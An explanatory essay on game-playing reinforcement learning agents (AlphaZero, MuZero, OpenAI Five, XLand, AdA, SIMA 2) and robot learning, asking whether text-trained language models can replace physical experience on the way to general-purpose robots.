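# From game-playing AI to general-purpose robots, and whether text can replace physical experience

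## What is being compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a computer system that could do most of the mental work people do, rather than one specific job. Researchers have tried to build it in two ways, which differ mainly in where the system gets its knowledge. In the older approach, a program acts, receives a score for the results, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Researchers tested this approach on chess, then Go, then video games, though the early chess programs relied more on hand-written rules than on learning. Many researchers expected to extend game-playing methods to robots that would sense a room and pursue goals in it. In the newer approach, a program processes an enormous quantity of writing and learns to predict how each passage continues, without an opponent or a body. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude grew out of this approach.

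Silver and Sutton (2025) make nearly the same distinction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Neither is neutral, since Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on learning from reward and Silver led the team behind the Go program AlphaGo. They credit training on human-generated data with a "sweeping level of generality", but predict that the next agents will get superhuman abilities mostly from their own experience. In a talk that Physics World reported, Silver compared today's systems to a student cramming for an exam, and the systems he hopes for to a baby exploring its world. The comparison omits the student's years of physical experience since infancy, which a program that has processed only text lacks.

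### Acting for reward

Suppose someone asks a household robot to clear a table after dinner. The table holds four plates, some cutlery, a half-full glass of wine, a lit candle and a laptop that a guest left behind.

The robot works in a loop that textbooks have drawn for decades, and World Labs describes it simply in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). An agent (a person, a robot or a piece of software) takes an action, which changes the state of the world, meaning everything that is true of the world at that moment. The agent receives only observations, which are a partial view of the state, and uses them to pick its next action. On the dinner table, the state includes the fork under the napkin and the exact weight of the wine. The observations include only what the camera and the sensors in the arm register, so the fork is missing from them.

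*Reinforcement learning* adds a numerical reward to this loop. The agent receives the reward after an action or a long series of actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. An engineer might award one point for every item that reaches the kitchen counter whole and subtract ten for every breakage. The points often arrive long after the choice that led to them. For example, a robot that balances a glass on top of the plates loses no points until it starts to move and the glass falls and breaks. The robot can discover a better way of carrying plates only by trying new ones, which takes computer time in a simulator and can break plates in a real kitchen.

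Training changes the *policy*, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action *a* when the world is in state *s*. A robot has only observations in place of *s*. Its policy is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, that turns camera images into motor commands.

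A *world model*, by contrast, predicts what will happen next, whether or not the agent acts. For example, it might predict that the candle will burn down by itself, or that the plates will slide if the gripper pulls the cloth. A robot with a decent world model can predict the result of an action before risking the plates. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and test alternatives on it.

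The term "world model" has since taken on several meanings. Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company that works on world models, uses it for whatever enables an agent to predict the consequences of its own actions, according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). World Labs, which sells a world model, applies the term to programs that draw a scene, programs that simulate its physics, and programs that choose actions, though the last are closer to policies as described above. It helps to distinguish prediction from choice, because a perfect forecast of how a falling glass shatters does not determine whether a robot should let go of it, and a simple reflex, such as closing the gripper whenever something touches it, works without any forecast.

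Behaviour is *goal-directed* when the agent chooses its actions because of the outcome it predicts from them, and changes them when circumstances change. If a dish rack is where it was yesterday, an observer can't distinguish a goal-directed robot from one that replays yesterday's arm movements. If the owner has moved the rack, the goal-directed robot will take a plate to the new location, while the other will set it down where the rack used to be.

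*Sensorimotor experience* is what an agent learns by sensing the world, acting on it and sensing the result. For example, if a robot's wrist dips because a plate is heavier than it looked, the robot can learn to use more force on the next lift. An *embodied agent* gets such experience through a body, which may be simulated. A chess program also acts and observes the result, but it doesn't have to deal with physical effects such as weight or spilling.

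### Predicting text

A *language model* is a neural network whose first training task is to predict the next piece of text. Given "She carried the glasses to the kitchen two at a", the network outputs a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token the writer used, "time", and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to make "time" more probable. It repeats this on other passages, through trillions of tokens. Developers call this first stage *pretraining* because more training normally follows. Some of that later training uses rewards, so the two routes overlap in practice.

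Pretraining a language model involves no actions in the sense that matters for a robot, because the model's predictions don't change the text it learns from. If it gives a low probability to "time", the sentence still ends with "time". A robot that drops a plate during training then sees a broken plate, so its behaviour produces the data it learns from. Gao (2020), in *Building AGI Using Language Models*, argued that pretraining could still yield a world model, since writing is about the entire world and not just a single game board, but added that a world model alone is not an agent.

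### Before the first attempt

The comparison is between what each route gives the robot before it touches anything on the table. At the very start of reinforcement learning, the network gives it nothing, because its weights are random and the arm would flail. That comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody would use an untrained robot on a real table. After long practice in a simulator, on thousands of other tables, the policy would have learned a good deal, including how far to open the gripper for a plate lying flat, how fast the arm can swing before a stack shifts, and how to correct its grip when a rim begins to slip. None of this would be in words, and much of it might not carry over to objects the practice never included. If no simulated table ever held a laptop, the policy was never rewarded or penalized for how it handled one, and it might well carry the laptop on this table to the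 sink with the plates.

A language model trained only on text has nearly the opposite resources. Because people have written about many dinners, it can produce a sensible list of steps: putting out the candle before reaching across it, asking whether anyone still wants the wine, taking the glass separately, and leaving the laptop alone. It may even produce rough figures for the weight of a dinner plate or the slipperiness of wet glass, since people have written those down too, but no existing document records how this gripper slips on that glass. The model also has no information about the table until someone describes it in words, and something else must turn the model's written output into motion.

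### Facts, meaning and movement

Whether text can replace physical experience is at least three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

Facts are the most straightforward case. Can a system learn from text that flames burn, that red wine stains linen, or that a glass on a stack of plates is more likely to fall than one on the table? A tester can find out by asking it, and it can answer in text, so the test doesn't require a body. Planning the evening's work, such as moving the glass before the plates, depends largely on this kind of knowledge.

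Meaning is harder to test. Inside a text-only model, the word "glass" is connected only to other words, such as "wine", "fragile" and "window". *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol, or an internal state, and the thing in the world it is about. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree over whether links among words can provide grounding, or whether perception and physical action must be involved at some point. A perfect score on questions of fact would not settle this, because both sides could accept the score and still disagree about whether the model's word "glass" refers to glasses.

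Skilled movement is a different kind of ability, such as gripping a wet glass and tightening the hand within a fraction of a second when the glass starts to slide. In the Fortune article, Martial Hebert, a roboticist and dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the example of picking up a coffee mug. This involves the geometry of the scene, the motion of the hand and the physical contact with the cup, which he considers far more complex than predicting the next word of a sentence. People who lift mugs every day would struggle to say how hard they squeeze, so they have probably written down very little of this knowledge.

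Knowledge of an object and skill in handling it can occur separately. A waiter with a numb hand knows what a glass is and what happens when it falls, but may still drop it. A dog can catch a ball without having a word for it. So a robot's fumbling a mug doesn't show that the word "mug" is meaningless to the model controlling it, and a model's high mark in a physics exam is poor evidence of how well it can grip things.

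### Text alone, and text with pictures

A *text-only model* is a language model trained without images, sound, video or robot data, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). The leading models of 2026 are mostly multimodal, meaning they handle several kinds of data, but people still call them language models. Isola (2026) explains in a footnote to *Robot-Use Agents* that he uses "LLM" (large language model) for agents like Claude, which evolved from language models and now also work with other kinds of data. *General model* is a less misleading name for a large model trained for many purposes on text, code and usually images, but not built for robots.

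OpenAI has disclosed some of the training material for one such model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, lists more than ten trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images (including natural scenes, objects and people), and more than a million hours each of audio and video. But OpenAI describes the audio and video as represented "in part" through written stand-ins such as transcripts, and elsewhere in the document it mentions only the stand-ins. It is therefore unclear how many hours of actual video were used in training.

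The form also has a box for other kinds of data, which would presumably include robot sensor records, and OpenAI did not tick it. This is only weak evidence that Astra was not trained on robot material, because a film of a robot arm counts as video and a log of joint angles could count as text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Astra on a set of standard robot tasks in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, and they also say they cannot rule out that Astra's pretraining included material related to those tasks.

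In a group of experiments from 2026, researchers connected general models directly to robots without adding any robot-specific training. Software called a *harness* passes observations to the model and turns its output into actions. These observations include images as well as text. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Astra received three camera images at every turn, along with the positions of the robot's arms. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's researchers gave their models pictures of the scene and force readings from the gripper after each movement. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) also supplied camera images and the robot's state, and sometimes depth or touch readings.

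Zhou and colleagues contrast general models with two kinds of system that need training on robot data. Developers build a *vision-language-action model* by taking a model of images and text and training it further on robot data so that it outputs movements. A *world action model* predicts future images and the robot's actions together. An attempt is *zero-shot* if the model has had no demonstrations of the task and no training on it. A model making a zero-shot attempt to clear a table may still have been trained on thousands of photographs of tables.

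These experiments use pictures during training and during the attempt itself, but either use is possible without the other. A text-only model could in principle run the same robot if separate software described each camera image in words, and Astra would still have been trained on a billion images if it received only text during the attempt. If Astra cleared the dinner table, its success might be due to the text, the training images or the live camera view, and the result would not show how much each contributed. A failure would be just as hard to interpret, because a dropped glass might point to something that text cannot teach, but might also result from a poor camera angle, a harness that permits only coarse movements, or a model that replies too slowly. Measuring the contribution of text would require two models that are identical except for the pictures.

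## How does a game-playing program choose its moves, and what is its goal?

In 1997 Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It chose its moves by looking ahead. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, so the possible continuations form a tree that soon becomes too large for any computer to search completely. The program therefore has to stop searching partway through the game and estimate who is ahead.

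In Deep Blue, that estimate came from an *evaluation function* written largely by hand. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in Stockfish, a later chess program with a very similar design. The function scores features of the position, such as the pieces left on each side, the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

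The program then searches on the assumption that both players will choose what is best for themselves. Suppose White is considering two moves. After the first, Black's best reply leads to an even position, with a score of 0. After the second, one of Black's replies wins a rook, for a score of −5. The second move is then worth at most −5, whatever Black's other replies lead to, so the program can skip those replies and play the first move. Programmers call this shortcut *alpha-beta pruning*. Even with it, Deep Blue relied on enormous speed. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), which presents doubts that such programs will lead to AGI, gives its speed as 200 million positions per second.

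### From written rules to learned judgment

This method didn't work for Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. One difficulty was the number of legal moves, about 250 per turn. The greater difficulty, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, was that nobody could find good rules of thumb for judging a position.

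DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, got around this with AlphaGo, which learned its judgment from examples. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its two neural networks. The *policy network* takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves, a task rather like predicting the next word of a text, and then improved it by reinforcement learning. The *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win, which it learned from games the policy network had played against itself.

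AlphaGo used both networks in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which extends the tree one branch at a time and concentrates on promising moves. The policy network narrowed down the moves to examine. AlphaGo judged the positions it reached by combining the value network's estimate with the results of quick, crude playouts to the end of the game. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

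Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves, merged the two networks into one, and dropped the playouts. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught one defeated it within the first 24 hours of training. In Go, at least, imitating human games helped a program at first but then limited how well it could play.

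### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero (2017) applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Before each move, it runs hundreds of *simulations*, which are imagined lines of play that start from the current position. Each simulation moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network then outputs a probability for each possible next move and a value for the position. The search includes that value in the running average for every move along the path.

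At each step down the tree, the program takes the move *a* with the highest score under this rule:

score(*a*) = *Q*(*a*) + *C* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

- *Q*(*a*) is the average value of the positions that simulations have reached through move *a*, from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
- *P*(*a*) is the prior probability, meaning the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
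- *n*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have already tried the move.
- *N* is the number of simulations that have tried any move from this position.
- *C* sets the weight of exploration. It equals 1.25 + ln((*N* + 19,653) / 19,652), so it stays close to 1.25 unless the search is very long.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full rule and uses AlphaZero's constants for board games. A DeepMind employee on the AlphaZero project posted the same constants in a chess forum thread, *Alphazero news*.

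The first term favours moves that have worked well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that White can make a quiet knight move or sacrifice a rook, and that the search has run 100 simulations:

| Move | Average value *Q* | Prior *P* | Visits *n* | Exploration bonus | Score |
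|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | 0.60 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.108 | 0.708 |
| Rook sacrifice | 0.55 | 0.30 | 20 | 0.179 | 0.729 |

The knight move has the better average and the better prior, but the next simulation tries the sacrifice because its average rests on only 20 visits. If this simulation ends in a position that the network values at only 0.13, the sacrifice's average falls to 0.53 and its score to 0.702. The knight move's score rises slightly to 0.709, so the following simulation returns to the knight. If the sacrifice had led to a good position, its average would have risen and the program would have simulated it more often.

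The search picks the opponent's imagined moves by the same rule, applied from the opponent's side, so it soon stops favoring plans that depend on the opponent blundering. In a match, the program plays the move with the most visits. During training, it picks moves at random with probability proportional to their visits, which gives the games some variety.

Those visits also supply the training data. If 75% of the simulations from a position went to the sacrifice, training adjusts the network to give the sacrifice a probability closer to 75% the next time. And when the game is over, training moves the network's value for each position towards the actual result. Silver and colleagues combine the two corrections in one quantity, which training makes as small as possible:

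*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

Here *z* is the result (−1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, 1 for a win) and *v* is the network's prediction of it. **π** lists the proportion of search visits each move received, and **p** lists the network's own move probabilities. The last term discourages extreme values in θ, the network's adjustable numbers. A better network makes the search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets. The program plays both sides, which researchers call *self-play*, so its opponent improves at the same rate as it does.

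*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a 1,000-game chess match in which AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so its learned judgment made up for a thousandfold difference in speed.

### MuZero, which learned its own model

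AlphaZero learned to play well, but DeepMind gave it the rules. For each move considered during the search, a simulator returned the exact resulting position. Nobody can write such a simulator for a stack of wet plates, and Schrittwieser and colleagues say that planners of this kind can't be applied directly to robotics because they depend on known rules.

Their program MuZero (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned world model in three parts. The first turns the board or video-game screen into a list of numbers called the *hidden state*. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search works as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to another without reconstructing the board or screen. In training,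 MuZero predicted rewards, values and moves five steps ahead, and training adjusted it to better match the rewards and results that followed and the moves its search had favoured.

This training only requires the hidden state to contain information that helps predict rewards and choose moves. The state doesn't have to look like a chessboard or contain enough information to redraw one. In a video game, it could leave out a cloud drifting across the background.

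MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. On 57 Atari games, it set new records for average and median score. However, planning helped much less in Atari than in Go. More search time made MuZero considerably stronger at Go, while in Atari the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model was less accurate for Atari. Such inaccuracy would matter a good deal for a robot working in a kitchen.

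### How much practice the programs needed

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its three-day run, and 29 million in a later run of 40 days. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, according to the 2017 paper. The Go figure applies only to that paper's 34-hour run, not the 13-day run described in the 2018 paper. Someone who played ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. MuZero's main Atari result took 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that used less data took 200 million frames, or about 39 days, and still scored far above human testers on the median game.

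Two later programs played video games that are a little more like the real world. In StarCraft II and Dota 2, players command units on a large map in real time and can't see most of what their opponent is doing. DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) first learned StarCraft II by imitating human games, then trained in a league of programs, some of which specialized in exploiting its weaknesses. Sublime reports that, according to DeepMind, AlphaStar practiced for the equivalent of 200 years. This second-hand figure may be unreliable, because Sublime's count of AlphaGo Zero's games is several times higher than DeepMind's own.

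OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, needed much more game time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes 180 days of training in which the system processed about a million time steps per second, each covering 0.133 seconds of the game. At a constant rate, this would come to about 65,000 years of play. The rate varied, so the calculation supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of years.

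In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although human players had abandoned over 40% of those wins. It played a reduced version of the game, with 17 of the 117 characters, and hand-written scripts chose the order in which it bought items. Unlike AlphaZero, it didn't search a tree of possible moves before acting. Its network took in the state of the game and output an action directly, about seven times a second.

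### In what sense does the program have a goal?

AlphaZero is goal-directed in the same sense as the robot that takes a plate to the dish rack even after the rack has been moved. If the opponent does something unexpected, AlphaZero searches again from the new position and may abandon its earlier line of play. It also finds strategies that nobody programmed. In several games against Stockfish, it gave up pieces for an advantage that appeared only much later.

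But a program can play well without that kind of lookahead. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero's network without any search, so it played whichever move it gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point gap means the stronger player should win about 75% of the time. The AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 with its full search. Training had shaped AlphaGo Zero's network to win, but nobody had built in a step that compares outcomes before a move. The network may do something similar internally, and we couldn't tell by watching it play. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI Five.

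Some game-playing programs are trained to pursue more than winning. AlphaZero is rewarded only for the result, so a half-point win in Go earns the same reward as a win by a large margin. OpenAI Five was also meant to win, but its designers found that training worked better with extra rewards for events such as collecting resources. It therefore learned to pursue a mixture of rewards that they hoped would lead to winning.

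In every case, the goal concerns only things inside the game. AlphaZero's chess network receives the recent positions of the pieces and a few facts such as whether castling is still legal, so its input would not change if an engineer reached for the computer's off switch. Its 4,672 possible outputs are all chess moves, and none of them distracts the opponent or prevents the engineer from switching off the computer. The reward comes from a scoring routine that DeepMind wrote, and the same algorithm would have learned to lose if that routine had scored a loss as +1.

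### Does playing better bring a program closer to wanting things in the world?

It is reasonable to argue that a game-playing program wants to win. Wanting something, in the practical sense, involves predicting what different actions will lead to, comparing the results, and accepting a loss now for a larger gain later. Game-playing programs improved by getting better at these things. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that a program could be both general and strong. MuZero removed the need for written rules, and OpenAI Five dealt with hidden information and with rewards that arrived minutes after the decisions behind them. Berner and colleagues describe games as "stepping stones" towards real-world problems. On this view, the same machinery would pursue an outcome in a real room if engineers replaced the board with a camera, the moves with motor commands,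 and the win with a clean table.

A program can become much stronger at a game without gaining any more contact with the world. Adding search to AlphaGo Zero's bare network raised its rating from 3,055 to 5,185, but its only input was still the stones on a grid, and its only action was still to place another. MuZero, by contrast, was about as strong as AlphaZero at chess but was a larger step towards robotics, because it could plan without its designers supplying the rules. A higher rating would not have shown that change.

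The AlphaZero algorithm was also more general than any player trained with it. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and the chess version can't play Go or do a physical task such as carrying a plate. Sublime makes a similar point about AlphaStar, which at first could play only one of its game's three factions and failed on maps it had not practised on, whereas even weak human players can cope with a new map.

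A high rating therefore doesn't show that a program has ambitions outside the game, so I.J. Good-style arguments from one to the other fail, but the replacement argument holds in a weaker form. A search that is good at reaching wins could be good at reaching other outcomes if someone supplies a way to observe the world, a model that predicts it and a reward that describes the desired result. Games make all three easy to provide. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to solve any zero-sum contest between two teams, as long as engineers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it in parallel. Clearing a table is harder because there is no opponent to provide steadily harder practice, a real kitchen runs only at normal speed, and someone still has to define a numerical reward for clearing the table properly.

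## How far did reward-trained agents get on the way from games to robots?

AlphaZero had six advantages that a robot in a kitchen lacks: known rules, a full view of the state, a clear score, play that is faster than real time, an opponent of matching strength, and automatic resets. After a loss, it could start again with the pieces back in place. If a robot drops a stack of plates, someone has to clean up and set out new ones before it can try again.

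A route from games to robots would give up these conveniences a few at a time:

| Next environment | What the program must now do without |
|---|---|
| An Atari game, played from the screen | Known rules, and an opponent of matching strength |
| StarCraft II or Dota 2 | A full view of the state |
| An open 3D world in which a person gives instructions | A clear score |
| A robot in a real room | Free resets, and play that is faster than real time |

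MuZero got as far as Atari games, and AlphaStar and OpenAI Five got as far as StarCraft II and Dota 2, where they again had evenly matched opponents. Nobody used one trained network at every stage from games to robots. Any continuity between stages was mostly in the training methods.

### The plans of 2016

OpenAI (2016) published a list of technical goals that June, signed by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They wanted an off-the-shelf robot to do basic housework, a single agent to play a wide variety of games (which they called "virtual mini-worlds"), and an agent to carry out complex tasks described in ordinary language. One collection of tests would cover all three goals, with a common format for observations and actions so that the same agent could attempt every test.

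OpenAI planned to work on these projects side by side rather than strictly in sequence from games to robots, and it expected progress on any one of them to help the others. The language project looked unlikely to succeed. The founders wrote that promising algorithms existed for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation or following complex instructions.

DeepMind's plan was closer to a sequence of steps. Vinyals (2016), in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, wrote that the laboratory had moved from 2D Atari games to 3D environments and Go. StarCraft came next because it was "a useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world". Players have to scout for hidden opponents, remember what they found and revise their plans as the game goes on. Vinyals also wanted to limit the program to a human rate of actions so it couldn't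 win on speed alone. He hoped the skills could eventually transfer to real tasks.

When OpenAI released Universe, a large collection of games and other software for training agents, it complained that agents "don't carry their experience along with them to new tasks", according to bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform*. It said they start from scratch and "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". OpenAI proposed training one agent on a wide range of tasks so that it could build up general knowledge of the world.

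### XLand: a world that generates its own games

DeepMind tried this remedy on a very large scale. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) trained agents in XLand, a simulated 3D world whose software generates both the arenas and the games. It builds an arena from blocks and ramps, scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, and gives each player a goal made of simple relations such as *near*, *on*, *holding* and *seeing*. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to keep an opponent in view. The player earns one point for every time step at which its goal is true. The agent receives a first-person picture and a description of its goal but not its score, so it has to judge from the picture whether it has succeeded.

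Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent anything, so the software first tested each one ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent reliably beat the random player but did not yet score highly. As the agent improved, the tasks that passed became harder. This filtering partly replaced the evenly matched opponent that AlphaZero got from self-play.

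Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation. In the first two generations, an agent earned a reward for achieving its goal and then another for undoing it, which encouraged it to move things around. When the researchers removed both this trick and the selection of tasks, the agent failed to learn any meaningful behaviour.

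The final agent scored at least one point out of a possible 900 on 95% of the test tasks it had never practised, and the remaining tasks were impossible even for a person. It averaged 585 points on hand-designed games, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

In one of these tests, the agent had to reach a purple pyramid on a raised floor with no ramp, a situation that never occurred in training. It threw objects around until a slab landed with one end on the upper floor, then used a gadget to freeze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues call this tool use, but they also suggest that the agent may just move things around when it doesn't know what to do. DeepMind admits in *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) that such behaviour often looks accidental, although it happens consistently.

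Each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion time steps, or about 850 years of play, since a two-minute XLand game has 900 steps. The trained agents could then learn some difficult new games in 30 minutes of extra training, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. But those 30 minutes of computing contained 100 million steps, or about five months of game time, and a robot in a real room would need the full five months.

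### AdA: learning during the test

An agent that needs 100 million steps to adapt isn't much use in an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) therefore trained an agent called AdA to adapt without any change to its network. The team added hidden rules to XLand. For instance, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a new object appear in their place. AdA got several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The software reset the world between attempts but left AdA's memory intact, and training rewarded AdA for using early attempts to discover the rules and score more on later ones.

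On over 80% of the new test tasks, AdA scored higher on its last attempt when it was given more attempts. In a task where combining the wrong pair of objects leads to a dead end, it tried combinations until it found the right one, then repeated it with less wasted movement. On 30 hand-designed tasks, its scores rose with practice about as fast as those of human players, though the comparison is rough because the players complained of lag. The human players could also solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required pushing one object with another, a situation XLand almost never generates.

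AdA could learn from a few minutes of experience, as a robot needs to. But reaching that point took 100 billion training steps, or over 400 years of simulated play, and AdA had only learned to experiment with coloured shapes, under rules that all came from the same small family.

### SIMA 2 and NitroGen, which began with human play

Later agents for virtual worlds got much of their ability from people. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) further trained Gemini, Google's general model, first on recordings of people playing commercial 3D games and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check. SIMA 2 sees only the screen, not the game's internal state, and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. In the games it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to human players, although it remained weak at combat.

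The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without this extra training. Even after the team had worked on the prompts, the smaller version, on which SIMA 2 is based, succeeded at only 3.2% of the tasks and a larger one at 7.0%. They conclude that skill at acting in a 3D world doesn't emerge from pretraining on language and images, though this conclusion applies to 2025 models playing through a keyboard and mouse.

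SIMA 2 carried some of its skill into new games. In ASKA, a Viking survival game it had never seen, it beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. People new to the game completed about 32% of a sample of the tasks on their first attempt, and the SIMA Team thinks the agent is approaching that level. The team warns against reading too much into the comparison, because people tended to run out of time while the agents tended to explore badly.

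Commercial games don't award points for tasks like gathering berries, and a robot working in a kitchen would have no built-in score either. To train SIMA 2 without one, the team had Gemini invent tasks, watch a video of each attempt and rate it from 0 to 100. After SIMA 2 trained on its own rated attempts at a fixed set of ASKA tasks, its scores passed the threshold for success across the whole set and exceeded those of human players on some tasks. The agent and its judge both came from the Gemini family of models, though the team had adjusted the judge's instructions to bring its ratings in line with human preferences.

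Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called this an interesting result because earlier attempts at a system that plays many games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from the picture alone as "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He was more guarded about the move to robotics, saying that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

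NitroGen departs further from learning by reward. NVIDIA trained it on 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games, using a design borrowed from its models for humanoid robots. The model learned by imitation, predicting from the picture on the screen what the human player did with the controls. NVIDIA reports that it performed up to 52% better than earlier methods when it had only a little data from a new game. Forty thousand hours is less than five years, compared with the 850 years an XLand agent needed. The two systems did different things, so these figures don't measure their relative efficiency, but they do show why developers turned to recordings of people, who have already done most of the exploring.

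### Grasping with real arms

Researchers were already using rewards to train physical robots. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) had seven robot arms at Google practise picking objects out of bins, making about 580,000 attempts over four months. The reward was 1 for lifting an object and 0 for failing, minus a small penalty for taking longer.

The network estimated a quantity called *Q*(*s*, *a*), the future reward to expect if the arm makes movement *a* when the camera shows picture *s*. Before each movement, the software scored many candidates and picked the one with the highest *Q*. In simplified form, training pushed the estimate towards this target:

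*Q*(*s*, *a*) → *r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next picture, and the last term is the value of the best movement available from there. The factor γ is slightly below 1, so that rewards count for less the later they come. Suppose γ is 0.9 and pushing two blocks apart makes the next grasp certain to succeed. The push brings no immediate reward, but it has a value of 0.9, so the arm can learn to make it. QT-Opt's arms learned to separate objects before picking them up, and to try again when something slipped. They succeeded in 96% of attempts on objects they had not practised with.

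This is the clearest case of a robot learning from rewards in the real world, but working from a bin kept two conveniences of games that a dinner table would not offer. After each attempt the arm could drop the object back into the bin, so resetting took almost no effort, and it was easy to check whether the gripper held something.

The arms also couldn't practise faster than real time. NVIDIA's researchers generated 2 billion grasps in simulation for GraspGen-X, a model that proposes grasps for many kinds of gripper. A single arm working at QT-Opt's pace would need more than 300 years to make that many.

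### The hand that turned a Rubik's Cube

OpenAI also used simulation. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), it trained a network to control a five-fingered hand, using the same large-scale reinforcement learning system that had trained OpenAI Five to play Dota 2. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and the network only had to carry out the turns without dropping the cube.

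OpenAI's robot hand needed 13,000 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team*. The best system succeeded 60% of the time on scrambles that take 15 turns to undo and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which take 26, but both rates come from only ten trials. The best results also relied on a cube with built-in sensors that measured how far each face had turned, so the system didn't have to work this out from camera images. Still, the hand could keep manipulating the cube when researchers tied some of its fingers together or put a glove on it, even though it had not trained under either condition.

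### How practice in a simulator carries over to a machine

A simulator is always somewhat wrong. Its friction is too high or its motors respond too quickly, and a policy trained in it may come to depend on the errors. Engineers often deal with this by *domain randomization*, which means changing the simulator's physics from one practice run to the next. If ξ stands for one set of physical properties (friction, weights, motor strength, delays) and *p* for the range from which the software draws them, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

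*J*(π) = the average of *R*(π, ξ) over values of ξ drawn from *p*

*R*(π, ξ) is the total reward the policy earns under those properties. No single version of the simulator has to be accurate. Researchers hope the real machine will behave like another version drawn from the range.

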